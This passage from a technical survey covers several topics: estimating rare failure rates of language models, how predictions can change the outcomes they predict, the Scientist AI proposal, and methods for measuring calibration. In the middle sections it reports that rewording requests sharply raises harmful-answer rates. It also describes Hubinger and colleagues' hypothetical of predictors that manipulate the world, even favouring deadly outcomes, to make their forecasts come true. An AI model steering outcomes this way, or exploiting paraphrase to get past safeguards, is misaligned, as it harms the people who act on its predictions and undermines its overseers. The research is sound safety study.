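A developer can also try to estimate how often a model fails when the failures are too rare to appear in ordinary tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied how often random inputs make small transformers choose a particular next token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

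Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes the relevant inputs 10,000 times as common, each one counts as 1/10,000 of an occurrence. An event with a probability of one in a million then appears in about 1% of samples. Activation extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often activations drawn from it would produce the rare output.

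Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it can miss some that a better search would find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability that a random input has that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hashes as random.

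*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, six successive steps with a 10% chance each produce a one-in-a-million event. This method was less biased, but its errors varied more between tokens.

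The best method depends on how bad it is to underestimate a risk. Wu and Hilton's loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which favours the extrapolation method that tends to overestimate. When the penalties for the two errors were roughly equal, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on two of the three models and tied on the other.

Networks with random weights can be analysed without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) approximates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. When an event's probability was below one divided by the number of samples, this was the most accurate method, while ordinary sampling did worse than always guessing zero. Trained language models are much harder to analyse this way.

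In principle, an estimate of this kind could rule out failure on every question. If every possible question has a probability of at least δ and the total probability of failure is below δ, no question causes a failure. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token questions, so δ can't be more than about 10⁻⁹⁴. The experiments on small transformers estimated probabilities only down to 10⁻⁹.

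### Rewording and repeated attempts

Because a model samples its answers at random, it can also fail on a small fraction of its attempts at a single question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The researchers could estimate the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a less safe version of each model and correcting for the difference.

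Rewording a request greatly changed the probability of a harmful answer, even when the new wording wasn't designed to defeat the model's safeguards. The researchers tested 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. In one case, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability will be low for another.

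These figures measure what a model writes, not the confidence it states. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence also depends on how a question is presented, even without hostile rewording. Someone who can try many wordings can keep the one that produces the most misleading confidence, so calibration on ordinary wordings doesn't guarantee calibration on the one they choose.

Developers can forecast some of the risk that comes from asking a model many questions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of a bad answer to each test question and extrapolate from the ten highest. They find that the negative natural logarithm of the highest probability tends to follow a power law in the number of questions. For example, if this value falls from 16 to 8 as the number of questions rises from 100 to 1,000, the forecast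 for 10,000 questions is 4, or a probability of 1.8%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. But the method assumes that the test questions and later questions come from the same distribution, and they considered only adversaries who don't adapt. A questioner who uses each answer to choose the next question can find bad questions much sooner than the forecast predicts.

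## Predictions that change what they predict

A proper loss rewards honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Most work on scoring forecasters assumes this, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956. The assumption often fails. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably run out of money, savers may rush to withdraw their deposits and cause the bank to fail. A lender who judges a borrower risky charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

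### A lower loss for a miscalibrated forecast

Suppose that stating a probability p makes an event happen with probability

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

Only a forecast of 50% is self-consistent, because stating 50% makes the event exactly 50% likely. Its expected log-loss is 0.693 nats. If the forecaster states 80%, the event becomes 68% likely and her expected log-loss is

−0.68 ln 0.8 − 0.32 ln 0.2 = 0.667

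So the miscalibrated forecast has the lower loss. Of its 0.667 nats, 0.627 is the entropy of the event and 0.040 comes from miscalibration. She saves 0.066 nats by making the event easier to predict, more than she loses by overstating its probability. Her best forecast is about 83.5%, which makes the event 70% likely. Stating 16.5% is equally good, so minimizing the loss gives her a reason to push the event's probability away from 50% but not to prefer either direction.

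Her incentive is even stronger under squared error. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which is highest at 50% and lowest at 0% and 100%. She does best by claiming that the event is certain, although it then happens only 80% of the time.

For any smooth f with slope f′, the expected log-loss changes with p at the rate

(p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) − f′(p) ln(p / (1 − p))

The first term is zero for an honest forecast. The second is what the forecaster gains or loses through her influence. Setting the total to zero gives

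p − f(p) = f′(p) × p(1 − p) ln(p / (1 − p))

An honest forecast can therefore minimise the loss only if it is exactly 50% or if small changes to it wouldn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) proves a similar result for all smooth, strictly proper losses. If the relation between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, the forecast that minimises the loss is almost never honest, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

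### How dishonest the best forecast can be

In the last formula, the factor p(1 − p) ln(p / (1 − p)) is never above 0.224, so if the slope of f is at most L, the best forecast under log-loss is off by at most 0.224L. That is about 13 percentage points for L = 0.6 and about 2 for L = 0.1. Under squared error the limit is L/2, or 30 and 5 points.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a general version. Let g(p) be the slope of the expected score of an honest forecast of p, and g′(p) the slope of g. For a yes-or-no event,

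|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |g(p)| / g′(p)

If L is below 1, the best forecast is also within 1/(1 − L) times this limit of the self-consistent one.

A loss for which g(p) = e^(Kp) can make the limit as small as desired, since g/g′ is then 1/K. But with L = 0.6, keeping the forecast within one percentage point of the truth requires K = 60. A small misstatement is then penalized about 22,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%, so training on this loss would do little to make probabilities near 50% accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper loss with such a tight limit has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper loss can make the limit arbitrarily small, so changing the loss can't solve the problem for a distribution over a whole vocabulary.

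They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, using squared error. The best forecast differed from the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10, equivalent to moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. These were toy problems with linear effects, and they don't show how much influence real forecasts have. Chan (2022) studied a related model of yes-or-no forecasts in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* and also found that strictly proper losses can reward manipulation. Chan then constructed a simple class of scoring rules that avoids this.

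### Retraining on the results

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the general framework. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively optimal if no other parameters θ′ would give a lower average loss on D(θ′), the distribution that deploying them would create. It is performatively stable if no other parameters would give a lower average loss on D(θ).

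A developer who accounts for the model's effect on outcomes while optimising it looks for the first kind of model. A developer who repeatedly retrains on new outcomes, treating each batch as given, can only settle on the second kind. In the opening example, a forecaster who starts at 80% sees the event happen 68% of the time and switches to 68%. Her next two forecasts are 60.8% and 56.5%, and after ten rounds she is at 50.2%. If she can state any probability and the loss is strictly proper, a stable forecast always matches the event's probability once the forecast has had its effect. A stable model from a limited family can still be miscalibrated, like the logistic regression described earlier.

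*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition under which Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point:

ε < γ/β

ε is the most the distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ as the parameters change, and its slope must change at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data. For squared error in the opening example, γ = β = 2 and ε = 0.6, so each round leaves at most 60% of the remaining distance. A neural network's loss doesn't curve upwards everywhere, so the theorem doesn't cover language models.

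Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a traffic forecast discourages people from driving, so that when it gives a jam probability p, a jam happens with probability 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 80% moves to 20% after retraining, then back to 80%, and keeps alternating. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining converges in more cases, and faster, when it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the traffic example, pooling the first two rounds would give a forecast of 50%, where the forecaster would stay.

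Stable and optimal models can be close. Suppose that stating p makes an event happen with probability 0.6 + 0.2p, a version of a coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues. Retraining then leads to an honest forecast of 75%, while the lowest expected squared error comes from stating 83%, which makes the event 77% likely. In the opening example, however, retraining leads to 50%, the forecast with the highest expected squared error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes the same behaviour in an example where ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, here between 0.5 and 1. A developer who wants only a low loss would consider the 50% result a failure, but it is the right result for someone who wants honest forecasts.

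Honesty doesn't determine which outcome people get. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run are all self-consistent. In their formula, retraining moves any forecast below 60% to 10% and any forecast above 60% to 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected log-loss, even though the 90% forecast probably ruins the bank.

Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward a model for influencing outcomes, because the text already exists and the model's predictions can't change it. Reinforcement learning can, for example when a model tells students how likely they are to finish a course and receives a reward based on the Brier score. The model could get a higher reward by discouraging students who might otherwise have finished. RLCR, as tested on maths and trivia, avoids this problem because the confidence a model states after answering can't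 change whether the answer is correct. A developer can also create the incentive without reinforcement learning, by releasing several versions of a model and keeping the one with the lowest loss on real outcomes. In the opening example, the developer would keep the version that states 80% over the honest one.

### Predictors that foresee their own effects

A model might learn to exploit its influence even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a language model that knows enough about the world to predict how people will react to its output. The model's predictions never influenced its training text, so training favoured neither accounting for these effects nor ignoring them. Its behaviour once its predictions do influence events therefore depends on how it generalises.

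Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts share prices for investors who act on its predictions. If it predicts a fall, investors sell and the price falls. Even investors who would rather see the price rise are better off selling once they expect a fall. A model that looked for predictions likely to come true would favour those that make the world easier to predict, and Hubinger and colleagues note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People would refuse to carry out a plan if the model predicted disaster, but their refusal would only lead the model to favour predictions that look good to them. The paper presents this as a plausible danger and reports no experiment in which a model behaved this way.

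One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its prediction. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might predict that something strange has happened, such as a hostile AI taking over. Letting a random number decide whether anyone reads the prediction provides a more ordinary reason for it to go unread, but other AI systems might still anticipate the prediction and act on it. Asking only about the past has a different problem, because a model that takes its own existence into account may predict a past that leads to its creation.

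Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor whose output isn't influenced by the effects it will have, a property they call consequence-blindness. They find this property hard to define, because a prediction can affect the world through its readers, through other AI systems and through the questions people ask next. They also don't know whether ordinary training would produce it.

### The Scientist AI proposal

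Bengio and colleagues try to design training so that a predictor has no reason to use its influence. Their proposal, Scientist AI, comes from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the danger as systems that quietly become goal-directed because developers train them to imitate people and optimise for outcomes.

The predictor estimates how likely one statement is, given another. Its target is the Bayesian posterior obtained by updating a prior over causal models of the world on a fixed dataset. The training loss must be zero only when every estimate matches this posterior.

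Before training, software labels each piece of data as either an observed fact, such as a measurement, or something someone said. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes a record that its author made the claim. To explain this record, the predictor must estimate whether the claim is true. Users can then ask the predictor whether the claim is true, whereas a base model predicts only what people would write.

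Training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of what happens when people use its predictions. The predictor can still learn to forecast those consequences. Developers may add these consequences to a later predictor's data, but can't use them to train the current predictor or choose between versions of it.

The formal definition uses symmetry. If swapping some future events changes neither the past nor the prior, training must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike. Bengio and colleagues describe a counter that moves left or right, where any probability between 25% and 75% becomes correct once the predictor states it. A predictor could steer this counter while staying perfectly calibrated. But a predictor that is symmetric between left and right can't steer the counter towards +5 from every position, because it would have to steer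 it towards −5 in the same way. It could still steer towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged.

The predictor must also learn what would happen if the system published a particular number. In the opening example, it would output 0.2 + 0.6p for each published forecast p, and separate software would then publish 50%. For the bank, this software would choose among the three self-consistent forecasts by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. If no forecast is self-consistent, it can publish the one that comes closest to being so. To teach the predictor how forecasts influence outcomes, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small cases in which they do and adding the results to the data.

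### The accuracy and safety arguments

The next table lists the main assumptions. The first six support the claim that the predictor will be accurate, and the last three support the claim that it will be safe.

| Assumption | Reason given |
|---|---|
| The prior includes a correct causal model of the world | Language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific model |
| The data are informative, and nobody has chosen them to cause harm | Choosing data this way would be difficult and is unlikely to happen by accident |
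| The same causal laws govern past and future | The laws of physics don't change |
| Facts explain what people say better than other statements do | One fact can explain many people's statements |
| The predictor understands statements as users mean them | Existing language models understand language well |
| The predictor approaches the posterior on nearly all questions in use | More computation brings it closer |
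| Few predictors with a given loss are dangerous | Serious harm takes many coordinated errors |
| Training doesn't greatly increase their share | No training signal points towards them |
| Answers based on the exact posterior would add little harm in total | None in general; it has to be checked or assumed for each use |

The main accuracy result limits false certainty. With enough training, for example, the predictor almost never states more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%. Such a case requires an error of more than 5 points, and the sixth assumption already makes errors that large rare, so the result follows almost directly from the assumption. The result allows exceptions on rare questions, and it doesn't guarantee that the posterior itself is correct.

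The design adds a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too much compared with giving no answer. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of that harm, under the posterior, by more than a set limit.

Now group all possible predictors into bands with about the same loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training increases the share in a band. Averaging over the bands gives, at every step of training,

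probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. But if training multiplies the share by as much as 1/R, the bound is 100%, which doesn't limit the probability at all.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require so many errors. For example, a mental-health chatbot might harm 100 users only if its guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors may well have a common cause. For instance, the false belief that gradual manipulation is harmless could produce all of them. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors would be less rare if the necessary errors lay in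 directions where a network can vary widely with little effect on its loss.

Nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. Randomly initialised networks almost never have a low loss, so researchers can't simply sample from the low-loss bands, which matter most.

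The last assumption in the table is necessary because small risks can add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.05 and the effects added together, the probability of that harm would rise from 0.1% to 13%.

### Limits, objections and criticism

The paper covers only the danger that the predictor itself pursues a hidden goal. It excludes misuse, mistakes due to too little data or computation, and harms that the posterior doesn't predict. It doesn't establish that agents built on the predictor would be safe, or that several such predictors would be safe together. It specifies what the labelling software must do but doesn't give a finished algorithm, and it reports no experiments.

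Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that any capable predictor will learn to change the world to make its predictions easier. They reply that the training data are fixed, so changing the world can't reduce the training loss. That reply alone wouldn't satisfy Hubinger and colleagues, who are concerned with how a model generalises when training gives no incentive either way. The stronger reply is that the posterior determines the right answer even to questions about the predictor's own influence. A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no freedom to manipulate, and the safety bound is meant to cover predictors that match it only approximately.

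Another objection is that a network may contain information that its outputs don't express. The design has the predictor support its answers with explicit statements and estimate the probability of each, so that people can inspect its reasoning. The paper acknowledges that this solves only part of the problem, since some of what the network represents may be impossible to put into words. The paper also addresses the objection that useful systems must act, for example by running experiments, and replies that separate, auditable software can take those actions.

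Outside critics have mostly addressed the wider Scientist AI proposal. The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before their effects. The 2026 paper restricts its causal models in this way. The post also warns that a predictor asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that includes building a dangerous agent. The guardrail is meant to block such answers, but it can do so only if the designers have specified the harm and the predictor detects it.

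According to the post, a predictor that can't explore is likely to fall behind AI systems that can. In his introduction to a 2026 interview with Bengio on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin says critics also think the approach would be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter. Bengio believes that developers can turn the same predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but the July 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

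## Measuring calibration from a test set

A developer can measure a model's calibration on a test set, a fixed collection of questions with known answers, whether or not a theorem applies to the model. For each question, she records the model's confidence v, between 0 and 1, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A small test set gives only a rough measure of calibration. If a model is right with probability p on each of n independent answers, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 answers at 90%, this is 3 percentage points, so a calibrated model will often miss the expected 90 correct answers by 3 or more. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 answers at 90% and 2,500 at 50%. Very high confidence is especially hard to check. A model that assigns 99% probability to its answers but is right only 97% of the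 time still has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 answers.

### Faults of binned calibration error

The usual estimate, binned expected calibration error, can change a lot when the predictions change only slightly. For example, if a model gives ten answers with 70% confidence and seven are right, its binned error is zero. If its confidence then rises to 70.1% on the seven right answers and falls to 69.9% on the three wrong ones, bins 10 points wide with an edge at 70% put the right and wrong answers in separate bins, and the error rises to about 0.42.

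| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 3 | 69.9% | 0% | 69.9 |
| 70–80% | 7 | 70.1% | 100% | 29.9 |

The binned error is now 0.3 × 69.9 + 0.7 × 29.9 = 41.9 points, although no confidence changed by more than 0.1 points. With bin edges at 65% and 75% instead, all ten answers would fall in one bin and the error would be 0.04 points.

Wide bins can also hide errors. If a model is right on 90 of 100 answers at 82% confidence and on 80 of 100 answers at 88%, the average confidence and accuracy in a bin from 80% to 90% are both 85%. Splitting the bin at 85% reveals an error of 8 points in each half.

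Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. In a bin of m answers from a perfectly calibrated model, the average gap is about 0.8√(p(1 − p)/m). With 1,000 answers at confidences close to 70%, ten equal bins give an expected error of about 3.7 points, and a hundred bins give about 11. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that this upward bias can differ between models, so it may distort comparisons as well as individual scores.

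Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of answers. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes equal-count bins as adaptive, because there are more of them where the model makes more predictions. They help when a model's confidence is nearly always above 90%. If a model's stated confidences are only a few round numbers, each number can be its own bin.

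### Removing the upward bias

The bias is easiest to remove from the squared calibration error. The squared gap in a bin includes the square of each answer's error, y − v, which is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. The estimator in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) leaves out these squares and averages only the products of errors from different answers. If the answers are independent and have the same confidence, the expected value of this average is the square of the true gap.

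Suppose 84 of 100 answers at 90% confidence are right. The squared gap is 0.06² = 0.0036. Leaving out the self-products gives

0.0036 − (0.84 × 0.16)/99 = 0.0022

which corresponds to a gap of 4.7 points instead of 6. The corrected figure can be negative when the measured gap is small. It also doesn't remove the error from grouping different confidences in one bin.

For the ordinary, unsquared calibration error, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* subtracts an approximation of the bias from the estimate. In simulations, the corrected estimate was much closer to the true error than the uncorrected one, especially with many bins or few answers, but the paper calls the method heuristic.

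### SmoothECE and the distance to calibration

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a smooth average. Their measure, SmoothECE, works as follows:

1. Take the error y − v of each answer.
2. Spread each error over nearby confidences with a bell curve of width σ centred on v. Any part of the curve that would fall below 0 or above 1 is reflected back inside.
3. Average the curves, so that positive and negative errors at nearby confidences cancel.
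4. Add up the absolute value of what remains over all confidences from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat with other widths until the result equals σ.

Widening the curve never increases the result, so only one width satisfies the last step. A binary search finds it quickly, so the developer doesn't have to choose a width.

In the ten-answer example, the errors at 69.9% and 70.1% nearly cancel, so SmoothECE is about 1.8 points, compared with a binned error of 41.9. If a model instead always assigns 60% and is right half the time, there are no opposing errors to cancel, and both measures are 10 points.

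SmoothECE approximates the distance to calibration, the smallest average change in the confidences that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the ten-answer example this distance is at most 0.1 points, since undoing the change restores perfect calibration. If d is the distance, Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that

d/2 ≤ SmoothECE ≤ 2√d

The bounds are loose. A SmoothECE of 5 points allows a distance anywhere from 0.06 to 10 points. But when either approaches zero, so does the other, which isn't true of binned error.

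A SmoothECE estimate still varies with which answers happen to be in the test set. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to 1/(σε²), where ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance requires four times as many answers. The SmoothECE software estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws new test sets from the original with replacement and recalculates SmoothECE on each one.

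When bins are necessary, *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the bin width to the binned error. Apart from sampling error, the sum is an upper bound on the distance to calibration, and it penalises wide bins. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the smallest sum that any number of bins gives is about 9 percentage points with 1,000 answers and about 2 with 100,000.

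*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) studies a related fix that adds random noise to the logits before measuring the error. The names of measures in this literature are easy to confuse. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) distinguishes two measures called Smooth ECE, and neither is the smooth calibration error that bounds the post-processing gap.

### Log-loss saved on held-out answers

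A developer can also fit a remapping of the model's probabilities on half of the test set and score it on the other half to measure how much it reduces log-loss, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did. Fitting and scoring on the same answers would overstate the reduction. Binned error has a similar fault because the accuracy in each bin is a remapping fitted to the test set itself. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) calls this the fit-on-the-test view.

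If a model assigns 90% probability to its answers and 80% of them are right, correcting the probability to 80% lowers log loss by 0.044 nats per answer. With 1,000 held-out answers, the standard error is about 0.010, so the reduction is easy to detect. If 88% of the answers are right, the reduction is only 0.0021 nats, and its standard error is also about 0.0021. Distinguishing that reduction from zero takes roughly ten thousand answers.

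Each parameter fitted on n answers typically adds about 1/(2n) nats to the loss on new answers, or 0.0005 nats when n is 1,000. A remapping with many parameters can therefore give a higher loss than no remapping, even when the model is miscalibrated. The reduction in held-out loss from remapping tends to understate the part of the loss due to miscalibration, while binned error with many bins tends to overstate calibration error, so reporting both is more informative than reporting either alone.

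Comparing two recalibration methods requires a measure besides calibration error, because replacing every confidence with the base rate would make that error almost zero. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) therefore plots calibration together with sharpness, which measures how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. Its plots showed the trade-off between two common methods, which were hard to compare in SmoothECE plots of the same data.

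### Tests with a stated error rate

None of these figures alone shows whether a model is calibrated. *T-Cal* (2022) develops a formal test of calibration and found no clear relation between image classifiers' debiased calibration errors and whether they passed the tests it ran.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) divides the design of a calibration test into four choices: the kind of prediction, the measure of mismatch, the hypothesis and the testing procedure. The paper covers forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperatures and robot positions, but much of it also applies to answers that are either right or wrong.

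Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and we count the right answers to test the hypothesis that it is right at least 90% of the time. If the model were right exactly 90% of the time, the chance of 84 or fewer right answers would be 4%. Rejecting the hypothesis at 84 or fewer therefore has a false-alarm rate just below the usual 5%.

This hypothesis is one-sided, so the test detects only overconfidence. Valentin recommends one-sided tests for safety, because a model that understates its accuracy makes its users more cautious. A two-sided test also detects underconfidence, so it suits a developer who wants accurate probabilities.

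A model that is right 85% of the time would pass this test 57% of the time, so passing is weak evidence of calibration. The table shows roughly how many answers at 90% confidence a one-sided test at the 5% significance level needs to detect overconfidence 80% of the time.

| True accuracy | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,500 |
| 89% | 5,700 |

With enough answers, however, every real model fails the test. If a model gives its answers a 90% probability and 89.5% of them are right, a million answers are enough to detect the difference, although few users would care about it. Valentin's solution is to allow a tolerance, typically between 1 and 5 percentage points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the test's hypothesis is that at least 88% of these answers are right. The test then rejects the model if fewer than about 8,750 out of 10,000 are right.

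Valentin describes this as equivalence testing, but the model still passes unless the data show it is unacceptable, so a small test set makes passing easier. A safety case should usually reverse the burden of proof. To show that a model's answers are right more than 85% of the time when it assigns them 90% probability, at the same 5% error rate, a developer with 100 answers needs at least 92 to be right. A perfectly calibrated model would reach that score only 32% of the time. With 1,000 answers it would pass almost every time, so whoever wants the model approved has to collect enough data.

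Testing several confidence levels creates more chances for a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% significance level, a perfectly calibrated model has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test uses 0.5%. The same correction applies when testing each subject separately, which can reveal overconfidence in one subject that underconfidence in another would cancel out in the overall average.

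For numerical forecasts, one test can cover all levels at once. Each forecast is a whole distribution, and the tester records the percentile at which the true value fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the share of percentiles below any point and the share expected there, and rejects at the 5% level if this gap exceeds

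√(ln 40 / (2N))

for N forecasts, which is 13.6 points for 100 and 7.1 for 365.

Valentin applied such tests to a year of daily temperature forecasts. A two-sided test rejected the forecasts (p = 0.001) because they were slightly biased. They passed a one-sided test, with a tolerance of 2 points, that checked only whether the stated ranges were wide enough. Someone studying the weather might reject these forecasts while a safety engineer accepts them, so the developer should choose the hypothesis before looking at the results.

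These tests also require her to fix the number of answers in advance. If she wants to check the results repeatedly as answers arrive, she can use e-values instead.

### Vocabularies, texts and judges

Language models pose difficulties that image classifiers mostly don't. Błasiok and Nakkiran note that verifying calibration of the whole distribution over K possible tokens takes a number of samples exponential in K. Testing only the top token avoids this but ignores all the other probabilities.

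One compromise tests each token in the vocabulary separately and averages the results, but most tokens occur too rarely to give reliable estimates. *Full-ECE* (2024) instead pools the probabilities of all tokens before sorting them into bins. Across different numbers of bins, its measure had a relative standard deviation of about 8% for each of two models, compared with 41% and 45% for the token-by-token measure. The paper calls the property it tests "full calibration", but this property is much weaker than calibration of the whole distribution, because too much probability on one token can cancel out too little on another.

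*Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues against treating every vocabulary probability as an independent prediction. Doing so can hide severe miscalibration. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens always gives 100% to a wrong token. If all 50,000 probabilities count equally, the average gap is only 2/50,000, or 0.004 percentage points, because nearly all of them are correctly close to zero.

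A different measure is the KL divergence between the model's distribution and human next-word probabilities, which *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) calls "human-likeness calibration error". This divergence also includes the loss from treating different contexts alike, so a perfectly calibrated model can score badly on it.

Tokens from one text are not independent either. For example, a model that misjudges the topic of a page may be overconfident throughout it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used about 90,000 predictions from 96 web pages, or about 940 per page. If the errors on a page had an average correlation of 0.01, these predictions would give only as much information as about 8,700 independent ones. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole texts rather than single tokens.

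For free-form answers, another language model often decides whether each answer is right, and its mistakes distort the measured calibration. Suppose the judge rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time then has a measured accuracy of

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%

so it looks overconfident by 4 points even if it is perfectly calibrated. More questions won't help. The developer can have people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, estimate both error rates and solve the same equation for the true accuracy.

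Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers adds sampling noise. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 60% of the time on half of the questions and 80% of the time on the other half, and those answers are right 60% and 80% of the time, respectively. If the developer takes ten samples per question, all ten agree on about 6% of questions. The model appears 100% confident on these, but its usual answer is right on only 79% of them, so it looks overconfident even though it is calibrated. Only more samples per question will reduce this error.

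### What temperature scaling can fix

The usual repair is temperature scaling, the method that corrected most of the miscalibration in Guo and colleagues' image classifiers. It divides every logit z by a temperature T, chosen to minimise log-loss on labelled examples:

q(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. With two options and T = 2, a probability of 95% becomes 81%, 60% becomes 55%, and 50% stays the same. The most probable option never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature is a single parameter, so a few hundred examples are often enough to fit it.

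At the best T, the slope of the log-loss is zero, which means that

average z of the correct option = average of Σ q(i) zᵢ

For logits zⱼ and temperature T, the log-loss on each example is ln Σ exp(zⱼ/T) minus the correct token's logit divided by T. The entropy is the same first term minus the mean logit under the model's probabilities, also divided by T. Choosing T to minimize log-loss makes these two subtracted logits equal on average. Temperature scaling therefore guarantees only that the average log-loss equals the average entropy on the examples used for fitting.

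Temperature scaling has one parameter, which can correct overconfidence that follows a similar pattern everywhere. It can't correct a model that is overconfident on law and underconfident on history, because any change that improves one makes the other worse. It also can't correct a model that gives "yes" a 50% chance when the true figure is 70%, because every temperature leaves 50% unchanged. Correcting that error requires an offset, as in Platt scaling. Using different temperatures for different groups can help, but fitting one per language removed less than a third of the calibration error in Du and colleagues' tests.

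A developer can apply the same formula to confidence stated in words by converting each percentage to a logit. However, a stated 100% has an infinite logit, so it stays at 100% at every temperature. A binned remapping can lower it.

When forecasts fail a one-sided test, Valentin suggests widening their stated ranges until they pass. Like raising T, this makes the forecasts more cautious and less informative. If the developer keeps adjusting and retesting on the same data, the test no longer has its stated error rate, so the final check needs new examples.

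### Benchmark figures for frontier models

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports calibration alongside accuracy. The benchmark, created with the Center for AI Safety, has 2,500 difficult questions across dozens of academic subjects. Each model gives an answer and states its confidence, and OpenAI's o3-mini judges whether the answer matches the reference. The calibration figure is the root-mean-square (RMS) error:

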